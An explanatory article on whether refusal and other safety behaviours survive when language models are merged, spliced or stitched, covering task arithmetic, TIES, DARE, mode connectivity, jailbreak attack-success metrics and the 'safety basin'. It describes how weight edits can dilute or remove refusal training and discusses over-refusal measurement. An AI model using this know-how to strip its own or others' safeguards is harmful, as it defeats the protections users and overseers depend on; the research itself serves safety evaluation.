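# Do safety behaviours survive when trained models are merged or stitched together?

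## How models are merged, spliced and stitched, and how safety is measured afterwards

Model merging builds one neural network out of several trained ones by doing arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. Two related methods are splicing, which copies whole layers or modules from one model into another, and stitching, which joins the early part of one network to the late part of another through a small translation layer. Developers merge and splice language models mainly to combine abilities, such as medical knowledge and general conversation, while researchers have mostly used stitching to compare what different networks have learned. The original models often have safety behaviours too, such as declining dangerous requests or admitting uncertainty. Nobody trains the combined model to keep those behaviours, so it may keep, lose or distort them, and an ordinary test of its abilities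 will not show which.

### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The numbers that define this calculation are called weights, or parameters, and even a small model has about a billion of them. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, 26 in Google's Gemma 3 1B and 32 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), changes the list and passes it on. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each position separately.

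Developers first train a model on a large body of general text. Then they fine-tune it with a much shorter round of training on selected examples, which slightly adjusts the existing weights. The model that a fine-tuning run starts from is called its base model, even if it is a finished chat assistant that already refuses some requests. Two models with the same base are siblings. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that ordinary fine-tuning typically changes a weight by no more than 0.002.

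That small change contains much of a model's safety training. Pretraining supplies the model's broad abilities (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Localizing Safety Alignment*), and later training largely determines whether and when it refuses. An operation that shrinks or overwrites the change can therefore alter what the model refuses while leaving it fluent and knowledgeable.

People combine finished models mostly to save money. Without merging, a team has to host a separate specialist model for each task, pay to train one model on everything, or fine-tune a specialist further and risk its forgetting earlier skills. Merging reuses checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that others have already published. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that people have used to merge thousands of models. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and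 Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ensemble, by contrast, has to store every model and combine their outputs for each query. A merged model takes as much compute to run as one parent (any model whose weights go into the combination).

Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, which has extra training on medical texts, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. One merge scored 39.2 per cent on questions from the US medical licensing exam, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model, and it beat both on a broad test of general knowledge. None of the six benchmarks in the comparison measured whether the chat model's refusals had survived. *BYOL* (2026), which describes adding low-resource languages to Gemma 3, did include safety checks. The merged models came close to the original assistant on social bias and toxic output, and the unmerged language specialists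 did worst. However, a model can pass these tests and still answer a request for instructions for making a weapon.

### Arithmetic on weights

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

It has one entry per weight and records the whole change that fine-tuning made. To merge several siblings, a developer multiplies each task vector by a mixing weight λ and adds the results to the base:

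θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i τ_i

A mixing weight of 0 leaves a parent out, a weight of 1 adds its whole change, and a negative weight subtracts the change. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes subtraction as a way to remove an unwanted behaviour such as toxic output. Plain averaging of n siblings sets every λ to 1/n. Averaging two parents therefore halves any change that only one of them made, including the changes from refusal training if only one parent had it. This need not halve the number of refusals, because behaviour doesn't necessarily change in proportion to the model's weights.

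The formula makes sense only if the parents share an architecture, so that the same position in each list refers to the same connection. In practice they also need a common base, because models trained from the same base usually have linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss (the error that training reduces) stays low along the straight line between their weights.

Some developers interpolate along an arc instead. The midpoint of a straight line between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either, and spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, avoids the shrinkage by moving along the surface of a sphere:

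SLERP(θ_A, θ_B; α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights and α is the share of the second parent. Goddard and colleagues take SLERP's success as a sign that the arc often has a lower loss barrier than the straight line. For siblings, the difference between SLERP and linear merging is hard to detect, because when Ω is small the two coefficients reduce to 1 − α and α, which is ordinary averaging. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B in two ways and measured a cosine similarity above 0.99987 in every layer (1 means the same direction), which is above the threshold at which MergeKit treats two vectors as parallel. At such angles, linear averaging shrinks the weights by about 0.01% at most. Their SLERP and linear merges scored within half a percentage point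 of each other on every test, as did the two medical merges in Goddard and colleagues' results.

A more consequential departure from averaging is TIES. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set out to fix two kinds of interference. An important change in one parent may shrink because the other parents barely moved that weight, and two parents may push the same weight in opposite directions and cancel. The method has three steps:

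1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The default recipe keeps the top 20 per cent; across eleven specialist models, that fifth performed about as well as the whole vector.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the surviving entries of all parents and take the sign of the sum. A single large entry can outvote several small ones.
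3. Average the agreeing entries. Take the mean of the entries whose sign matches the elected one. Zeros do not count towards this mean.

The developer then multiplies the result by λ (1 by default) and adds it to the base. In an invented example with four-weight models, one parent has learned to refuse and the other has learned mathematics. Trimming keeps the two largest entries of each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
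|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Maths vector | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Equal average | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Refusal vector, trimmed | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths vector, trimmed | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + | none |
| TIES result | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

The parents disagree on the sign of weight 1. Their entries sum to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the merge keeps the positive sign and leaves the maths entry out of the mean. Weight 2 keeps the full −0.6 because the maths entry there was trimmed to zero and no longer dilutes it. The refusal vector's 0.4 on weight 4 is larger than any entry in the maths vector, but it is removed because trimming ranks entries only within their own vector.

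The merge preserves refusal well in this example because the refusal vector is longer, about 1.08 against 0.39. If the lengths were swapped, mathematics would overwrite refusal just as readily, because the procedure takes no account of what an entry is for. In a real case, Choudhary and colleagues trained one parent model to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training, and the other to grade how harmful a medical prompt is. The refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer, and its sign prevailed in 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts. The two vectors were almost at right angles overall (cosine similarity 0.011), so the grading parent lost ground mainly because its vector was shorter, not because the two changes were generally opposed. This is one pair of small models, but the longer vector's advantage follows from the arithmetic of the merge.

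DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins a task vector at random. Yu and colleagues set each entry to zero with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5 the refusal vector above might become (1.6, 0, 0, 0.8). Every entry survives half the time at double size, so its average over many draws is the original value, and the same holds for the output of any linear step in the network:

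E[h] = h_base + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) · Δh = h_base + Δh

where h is the output and Δh is the part that fine-tuning added. The guarantee is about the average. A developer makes one draw, and for an entry of size δ the variance of that draw is δ²p/(1 − p), which is nine times δ² when p is 0.9. Such noise is tolerable when the entries are tiny. Yu and colleagues could drop 90 per cent of them, sometimes 99, with little loss in instruction following, mathematics or coding, but the method broke down on models whose weights had moved by around 0.03 through continued pretraining. Dropping 30 or 40 per cent without rescaling already did noticeable damage. DARE only prepares the vectors, and a developer still has to add them up by some other rule; the combination with TIES goes by the name DARE-TIES.

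### Copying parts and joining networks

Splicing copies whole weight matrices or layers from one model into another. Zong and colleagues, for example, built hybrids by replacing chosen weight matrices in a model without safety training with the matching matrices from a safety-trained one. They replaced all the attention weights, all the MLP weights, or a run of consecutive layers. For siblings, this is the merging formula with a mixing weight of 1 for the copied modules and 0 everywhere else. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) takes the top and bottom layers from a model fine-tuned on a language and the middle layers from one fine-tuned on mathematics, with averaged layers in between as a buffer. The buffer brought no statistically significant benefit, perhaps because the brief fine-tuning had left the two models' activations so similar.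 Splicing can also change a model's size. MergeKit's "passthrough" method, which *LLMTailor* (2026) describes as splitting and recombining models by layer, can stack layers from several parents into a deeper model. Hobbyists call this "FrankenMerging", and the popular Goliath-120b was made this way.

Stitching works on activations and leaves both parents' weights alone. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took the idea from earlier work by Lenc and Vedaldi and defined it for two frozen networks A and B. An input x runs through the first layers of B, a small map s translates the resulting activations, and the layers of A after layer ℓ finish the job:

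output = A_{>ℓ}( s( B_{≤ℓ}(x) ) )

Only s is trained. A map is needed because two networks may hold the same features in a different order, and connecting them directly would then fail. But s must be simple, such as one linear function applied to each token separately. A powerful map could learn to turn any representation into any other, so its success would not be evidence that the networks are compatible. Bansal and colleagues tested their map by stitching an untrained network to a trained one. The result performed badly, especially when the join was at a late layer, so the map was not solving the task by itself. They measure fit by the stitching penalty, which is the extra loss of the stitched network compared with A.

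Merging needs parents with identical architectures and, for good results, a shared base. Splicing needs only compatible shapes where the pieces meet. Stitched models can differ in width and training history, as long as s can convert one model's activations into a form the other can use. Merging may dilute or overwrite one parent's refusal training. Splicing and stitching leave the copied layers intact, but the layers that produce refusals may have been left out, or they may receive activations unlike those they had in training.

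### Counting refusals and harmful answers

Refusal is the safety behaviour that researchers measure most often. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To detect a refusal, researchers search for phrases such as "I cannot", ask a second model to judge, or, like Zong and colleagues, read every answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) writes it as

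attack success rate = (1/M) Σ f(c_i, y_i)

where M is the number of prompts and f is 1 if a judge finds answer y_i to prompt c_i harmful and 0 if not.

These two rates need not add up to 100 per cent. A model asked how to pick a lock might talk about the history of locksmithing, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. *OR-Bench* (2024), a large test of excessive refusal, calls refusal "a false binary" for this reason. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) labels hedging and academic framing separately from clear refusals and harmful guidance. So a merge that turns blunt refusals into vague deflections could sharply lower the refusal rate without changing the attack success rate.

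A model that refuses every request has a refusal rate of 100 per cent and an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Safety evaluations therefore also need to measure benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that a model answers. Tests of benign compliance concentrate on harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) traces many false refusals to an oversensitivity to particular words, and reports that a version of Llama 2 dismissed a question about blowing up a balloon as "not meaningful". Splicing can transfer false refusals along with the wanted ones. When Zong and colleagues copied all the MLP weights of a safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model into its base, the hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts and 33 of 100 harmless ones. When they copied only the attention weights, the hybrid refused 8 of the harmful prompts and 2 of the harmless ones.

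A different error arises when merging damages a model so badly that it repeats one word or produces fragments. Such a model can still get ideal scores for both attack success and benign compliance. Its output contains no usable instructions, so a harm classifier may well put its attack success rate at zero. The output also contains no refusals, so the model scores 100 per cent on benign compliance if every answer that is not a refusal counts, as in Choudhary and colleagues' tests.

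Judges can also err in the opposite direction. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, warns that a judge may mark broken text as harmful compliance. To prevent this, it uses a text-quality filter that passes 92 to 100 per cent of the models' normal output. It computes every safety rate on coherent answers only and reports the share of answers kept beside each rate. That share matters because a reassuring rate based on a fifth of a model's answers is weak evidence about the rest. The rubric in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) separates coherence from harmfulness by having the judge decide only whether text is mechanically unusable, so harmful, rude and very short answers all pass as coherent.

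### Recognition, honesty and broad misalignment

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) therefore measures detection separately from refusal. It averages how often the model says "yes, harmful" to harmful prompts and "no" to harmless ones, so a model that gives every prompt the same answer scores 0.5. Choudhary and colleagues use a finer test, in which the model assigns medical prompts to one of four levels of harm. The parent model they trained for this task graded 77.0 per cent of prompts correctly but refused only 0.8 per cent of jailbreaks, presumably because it had learned to reply with a grade. Guessing among four levels would score about 25 per cent, yet the base model scored 0.3 per cent, which suggests that it seldom produced a grade. A low score after merging may therefore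 reflect a lost answer format as well as a lost ability to recognise harm.

Honesty covers several measurable properties, none of which refusal benchmarks test. One is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Other tests count invented facts, or check whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the ones that produced it.

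Broad misalignment is harmful or hostile behaviour on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data. When it appears after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, researchers call it emergent misalignment. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) measures it by asking models open questions on topics such as boredom or ruling the world. A judge model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that score below an alignment threshold. A second judge from another developer agreed with the first at κ = 0.79, where κ is agreement corrected for chance, and a single human reader agreed with the first judge at 0.80 on 62 answers. These figures are decent support for the judge's scores, though the human sample is very small.

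To compare such different scores before and after a merge, Zhou and Rodolà use retention, the merged model's score divided by the parent's, with the base model's score set to zero:

retention = (merged − base) / (parent − base)

If the base model's score is not subtracted, retention includes what the base could already do. On a yes-or-no test, where guessing earns 50 per cent, Zhou and Rodolà found that omitting the subtraction inflated retention by about nine points. Choudhary and colleagues' linear merge refused 81.1 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 88.0 per cent for the refusal parent and 28.7 per cent for the base. Dividing 81.1 by 88.0 gives 92 per cent, but subtracting the base from both gives a retention of (81.1 − 28.7)/(88.0 − 28.7), or 88 per cent. On harm grading, the same merge scored 12.7, the grading parent 77.0 and the base 0.3, which gives a retention of 16 per cent.

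Zong and colleagues in effect built the subtraction into their choice of prompts. They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained parent refused and the base model answered. The parent therefore scores 100 and the base 0, so the hybrid's 61 refusals mean that it retained 61 per cent of the parent's refusals. This figure applies to prompts on which the two models disagree. On an unselected set, the hybrid's refusal rate would also depend on the prompts that both models refuse or both answer.

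## When two sets of weights can be averaged: linear mode connectivity

Plain averaging of two parents puts the merged model at the midpoint of the straight line between their weights. The network at that point may not produce sensible text, let alone refuse what its parents refused. Researchers study this by measuring loss at points along the line. Their results explain why developers merge siblings and seldom merge unrelated models. Some researchers also use these results to infer whether two models reach their answers in the same way, but that inference supports claims about safety much less than it may seem to.

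### The loss barrier

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the barrier between two sets of weights as

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }

where L is the loss on a chosen dataset and λ is the mixing weight of parent A. The square bracket is the loss the merge would have if loss changed evenly from one parent to the other. Two models have linear mode connectivity if their own losses are about equal and the barrier between them is close to zero.

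A language model's perplexity is e raised to the power of its loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) reports a barrier of 4.60 on Wikipedia text between two separately trained copies of Pythia 1B, an open language model. Since e^4.6 is about 100, the worst point on the line between them has roughly a hundred times the perplexity of the parents. A model at that point has lost its language ability, so its refusal rate would mean very little.

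### Reordered neurons

Two networks can have a high barrier between them even though they compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the network outputs x. Swapping the two neurons gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the output is still x because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. But averaging the two networks gives w = v = (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

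Nothing makes separate training runs put their neurons in the same order. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) points out that shuffling the neurons of an untrained network and repeating the same training produces the old solution with its neurons shuffled. Random initialisation makes both starting points equally likely. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order fully explain the barrier between any two ordinary training runs, and that the right reordering would remove it. The support is mostly experimental because, as Theus and colleagues note, formal proofs have been hard to find.

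No known method finds the right order of neurons exactly for large networks in reasonable time, so researchers use approximations. Weight matching pairs neurons that have similar incoming and outgoing weights. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs. Learned matching starts from one of these solutions, computes the loss at points on the line between the two models, and adjusts the alignment to reduce that loss. A 2022 method called Git Re-Basin removed the loss barrier between some image classifiers by reordering neurons.

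Transformers, the networks behind current language models, needed more than reordering, because there are more ways to rewrite their weights without changing what they compute. Attention heads can swap places. The activations that pass from layer to layer can rotate as a block, provided every layer that reads them undoes the rotation. Inside a head, any invertible matrix M can multiply the query weights W_Q if the key weights W_K absorb its inverse, since the head uses only their product:

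(W_Q M)(W_K M^−⊤)^⊤ = W_Q W_K^⊤

Theus and colleagues included these transformations when they aligned two small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch. Li and Shen extended the approach to larger models and let both parents move, where earlier methods had held one fixed. The barriers they measured were:

| Alignment | Small GPT-2-style model | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 1.57 | 4.75 |
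| Learned matching, one parent moves | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Learned matching, both parents move | not tested | 0.23 |

A barrier of 0.23 raises perplexity by about a quarter. For Pythia the barrier stayed low at 6.9 billion parameters, but it was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, another open model. Li and Shen attribute this to factors other than size, such as training data and initialisation. At 1 billion parameters, matching the weights by similarity did not help. The improvement came from tuning the alignment on text until the models between the two parents predicted text well. The alignment leaves each parent's behaviour unchanged, including its refusals, but the models in between were tuned only for text prediction.

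*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the reordering approach to models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that making networks wide enough can produce linear connectivity without reordering, if one also recalibrates how sharply the merged model's outputs favour the top answer. The merged network then behaves like an ensemble of its parents. People who merge language models rarely use either approach, because they avoid the problem by choosing sibling models.

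### Why siblings usually average well

Models fine-tuned from the same base model inherit its neuron order. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* by running Git Re-Basin's alignment method on fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model. The best alignment the method found for the neurons within each attention head left every neuron in place.

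Two networks that start from the same weights are not always linearly connected. In 2020 Neyshabur and colleagues found that image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model were linearly connected, while classifiers trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started from identical random weights. A plausible reason is that the neurons in an untrained network do not yet have settled roles, so small differences in the order of the data can lead two runs to different solutions. After pretraining, those roles exist and fine-tuning only adjusts them.

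The small size of the adjustment also helps, because the less the siblings have moved from the base, the more likely they are to lie in the same basin. Researchers use this term for a region where the loss is bowl-shaped (convex). The barrier between two models in such a region is zero, because a convex function never rises above the straight line joining two of its points.

### Siblings in separate basins

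Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuning does not always leave copies of the same model in one basin. They studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 fine-tuned on QQP, where it judges whether two questions are duplicates. Another 48 were fine-tuned on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Within a task, the copies differed only in random seed, which set the order of the training data and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the final classification layer.

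To group the models, they used a variant of the barrier called the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. It detects humps that a comparison with only the two endpoints can miss. On each task the models fell into two groups, with low gaps within the larger group and high gaps between groups. They then tested the groups on diagnostic sets, which contain examples built so that a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, a model that only checks for shared words will wrongly predict that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The dog was scared by the cat".

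| Task and test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, word-overlap traps (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary test (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, scrambled-word traps (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, familiar sources (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

F1 combines the fraction of duplicates a model finds with the fraction of its reported duplicates that are correct. The CoLA score is the correlation between a model's judgements and the correct ones.

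The MNLI result is the clearest. The two groups differ by half a percentage point on the ordinary test and by twenty points on the traps, even though they were defined using only loss on ordinary data. Still, the larger group also takes the shortcut most of the time, since it scores below the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve on the traps. On QQP, the ordinary test separates the groups more cleanly than the traps do, so it is a poor example of models that look alike until conditions change. The smaller CoLA group contains only one model.

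The pattern also depends on the base model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, and its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size between them but formed no clear groups. So a barrier between fine-tuned copies doesn't always mark a clear division in behaviour. For BERT, at least, longer fine-tuning did not bring the groups together. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, while those well inside either group moved deeper into it.

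### Models that rely on different cues

Lubana and colleagues proposed a precise definition of what it means for two models to work differently. They treat each input as generated from independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A model is invariant to an intervention if its loss does not rise, meaning it was not relying on that factor. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of interventions. The definition depends on which interventions someone thinks to test, and it does not describe the circuits inside the network.

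Lubana and colleagues added an easy cue to standard image datasets. In one dataset, the cue was a box of three by three pixels whose position indicated the object's class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained on the original images learned to recognise the objects. To confirm the difference, the researchers moved the box at random, or kept the box and swapped the picture behind it.

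The straight line between a box-reading network and an object-recognising one crossed a barrier, even after they had matched up the neurons. A curved path did not:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks, and θ₁₂ is a third set of weights trained to keep the loss low along the whole curve. The loss stayed low on the dataset used for that training, but accuracy on the altered images changed from one end of the path to the other. Somewhere along the path, the network switched from one cue to another without a visible rise in loss.

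They also fine-tuned box-reading networks on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), the new network usually stayed linearly connected to the old one and kept using the box. In one test, they took a network trained with boxes in 60 per cent of its images and fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images at a medium rate. It classified 75.7 per cent of clean test images correctly, but when the picture and the box disagreed, it gave the box's class 83.4 per cent of the time, where chance is about 10 per cent. They then added one training term that raised the loss between the old and new weights, and another that penalised different internal responses to images with and without the box. With both terms, accuracy on clean images was 74.1 per cent and agreement with the box fell to 8.8 per cent.

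These findings are only partly proven. Lubana and colleagues prove that if a network has enough spare neurons, any two solutions have a continuous low-loss path between them, however different their mechanisms. The proof follows easily from earlier work and does not show that the path is simple. Their central claim is that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after accounting for reordering neurons and similar symmetries. They present this as demonstrated in the abstract, but in the main text they call it a conjecture and support it with experiments.

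An appendix contains a theorem for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. Under the theorem, no reordering of neurons can linearly connect two models that rely on features of different complexity, where complexity is the number of straight-line pieces needed to separate the classes. Lubana and colleagues treat this as verifying the conjecture in a simple case, but the conjecture is that a barrier implies a difference in mechanism, and the theorem is about the converse.

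### From low loss to refusal

If the conjecture is true, a barrier that remains after the best possible alignment would be good evidence that two models work differently. In practice nobody knows whether an alignment is the best possible, and the two-neuron example shows that a barrier can separate two models that compute the same function. This is less of a concern for siblings, because their neurons already correspond.

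The absence of a barrier supports no matching conclusion. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this themselves: in a linear model, any two exact solutions can be averaged, whatever features they use. An invented example shows how this could affect refusal. Let h be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let k be +1 if the request contains an alarming word and −1 if not. Parent A refuses when h is positive, and parent B refuses when k is positive. In the test data, harmful requests always contain an alarming word and harmless ones never do, so h = k. A merge that gives parent A a mixing weight of λ has the refusal score

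λh + (1 − λ)k

which equals h on every test example. Every merge is perfect, and the barrier is zero. Now ask how to blow up a balloon, so that h = −1 and k = +1. The score is 1 − 2λ, and the merge wrongly refuses whenever λ is below one half. For a harmful request in innocent wording the score is 2λ − 1, and the same merges answer it. The behaviour reverses at the midpoint of a line on which the measured loss is constant.

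Real networks behave similarly. Juneja and colleagues traced a curved path between an MNLI model that relied on word overlap as a shortcut and a better model. Along this path, loss stayed nearly constant on ordinary MNLI examples but peaked partway on examples where word overlap is misleading. On the straight line between such models, loss peaked on the ordinary examples but not on the misleading ones. So loss on either dataset was a poor guide to loss on the other.

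The choice of dataset matters even more for refusal, because refusals are a tiny part of ordinary text. If a fraction ε of the test tokens belongs to refusals, the total loss is

L = (1 − ε)L_other + εL_refusal

If ε is 0.001, the loss on refusals could rise by 5, making the right refusal tokens about 150 times less likely, and the total loss would rise by only 0.005. That is far below the 0.23 that Li and Shen describe as a small barrier. On Wikipedia articles or mathematics problems, ε is practically zero, so the total loss would barely change.

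Measuring loss directly on refusals removes this problem, but the definition of the barrier creates another. The formula compares a merged model's loss with the interpolated loss of its parents. Suppose a safety-trained parent has a loss of 0.2 on refusal text and a medical specialist without safety training has 3.2. The midpoint can then have a loss of 1.7, much worse than the safer parent's, and the barrier is still zero. This is why Theus and colleagues require the parents' losses to be about equal before they call two models connected. Parents that differ in safety training fail that condition on refusal text. To learn what a merge does to refusal, researchers have to count refusals and harmful answers at points along the line between the parents and compare the rates with each parent's.

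### Predicting which models will merge

Siblings are usually connected, so connectivity alone is little help in choosing between them. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that a developer can take before merging to predict accuracy afterwards. They fine-tuned an image model on 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods, including plain averaging, TIES and DARE. For each pair they took 28 measurements, such as the angle between the task vectors, and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict the merged model's accuracy. They tested the predictions on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

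The average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the size of the image patches the model used. This corresponds to roughly a fifth to a half of the variation between pairs. Gradient distance was the most consistent predictor. A model's gradient measures how its loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and pairs with similar gradients merged better under every method. Removing the gradient measurements lowered the correlation by 0.13 to 0.15, while removing the simple comparisons of task vectors lowered it by about 0.01. The other useful predictors varied with the method, and a pair that merged well under one method could merge badly under another.

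In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) reach a different view, based on experiments with language models. They worked with adapters, small sets of trained weights that a developer adds to a frozen base model. Each of 639 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B corrected one factual error. They merged each adapter repeatedly with random others and scored it by how often the correction survived. Corrections survived more often when the base model was already close to the right answer. The size of the weight change was only weakly correlated with survival (0.10). In a second test on 81 tasks with Mistral 7B, adapters again survived merging better on tasks the base model already did well.

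Rahamim and colleagues conclude that whether an update survives merging depends mainly on the update itself, because the most robust adapters survived whatever they were merged with. But they had selected those adapters for surviving every merge they had tried, which makes the test less decisive. Zhou and colleagues object that the result comes from adapters and largely from one merging algorithm. The two groups also measured different outcomes. Rahamim and colleagues followed the survival of one update, while Zhou and colleagues averaged the accuracy a merge kept on both of its tasks. A merge that keeps all of one ability and 40 per cent of the other has the same average as one that keeps 70 per cent of each. That is a crucial limitation when a safety behaviour is merged with a capability, because the average does not show how much of the safety behaviour survived.

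Neither group measured refusal. If the finding about base models extends to it, refusal should survive merging better when the base model already tends to refuse than when fine-tuning had to create the behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues' merge of two Gemma models fits this prediction. The base model already refused some jailbreaks but almost never graded harm correctly, and the merge retained far more of the refusal than of the grading. But the parent model that supplied the refusal behaviour also had the much longer task vector, which could explain the result by itself.

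## How far weights can move before refusal fails

Merging moves a model's weights away from those of its safest parent. Refusal can survive some of this movement, but when it fails, it often does so with little further movement, because a small change in the model's internal scores can switch the opening of an answer from refusal to compliance.

### Refusal as a threshold

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, use these scores to define a refusal margin at the first token of the answer:

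m = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any compliance token

A positive margin m means that the model scores an opening such as "Sorry" higher than one such as "Sure". If the model chose only between those two tokens, its chance of refusing would be 1/(1 + e^−m).

For example, a harmful prompt might have a margin of −4 in an unsafe parent and +6 in a safe one. If the margin m changes linearly with the safe parent's mixing weight λ, then m = −4 + 10λ.

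| Mixing weight of the safe parent | Margin | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | +1 | 73% |
| 0.6 | +2 | 88% |
| 1 | +6 | 99.8% |

Most of the change happens between 0.2 and 0.6. A model that always picks the most likely token would switch all at once at 0.4. The linearity is only an assumption. Activations pass through many non-linear layers, so a real margin could curve or even dip between the parents.

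The equal average does well here because the safe parent's margin is larger than the unsafe parent's. With margins of −6 and +4, the same average would refuse only 27 per cent of the time. Each prompt has its own crossing point, and the closer together these points lie, the more abruptly the refusal rate on a large test changes along the line between the parents.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models at random and found that refusal changed abruptly. They used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they drew a random direction d, scaled it in every layer to the length of that layer's weights, and tested the model at θ + αd, where θ is the original weights and α ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. An α of 0.1 moves each layer's weights by a tenth of their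 length. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

The attack success rate barely changed when the weights stayed close to their original values, but it rose almost in a single step when they moved further away. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin, and they found that it was wider in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

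They also interpolated between the pretrained Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which amounts to merging a safety-trained model with its own base. The attack success rate was much lower at the chat end and stayed flat near it. The result at the pretrained end is harder to interpret because, in the chat format, the pretrained model often repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, and the keyword search counted this as a refusal.

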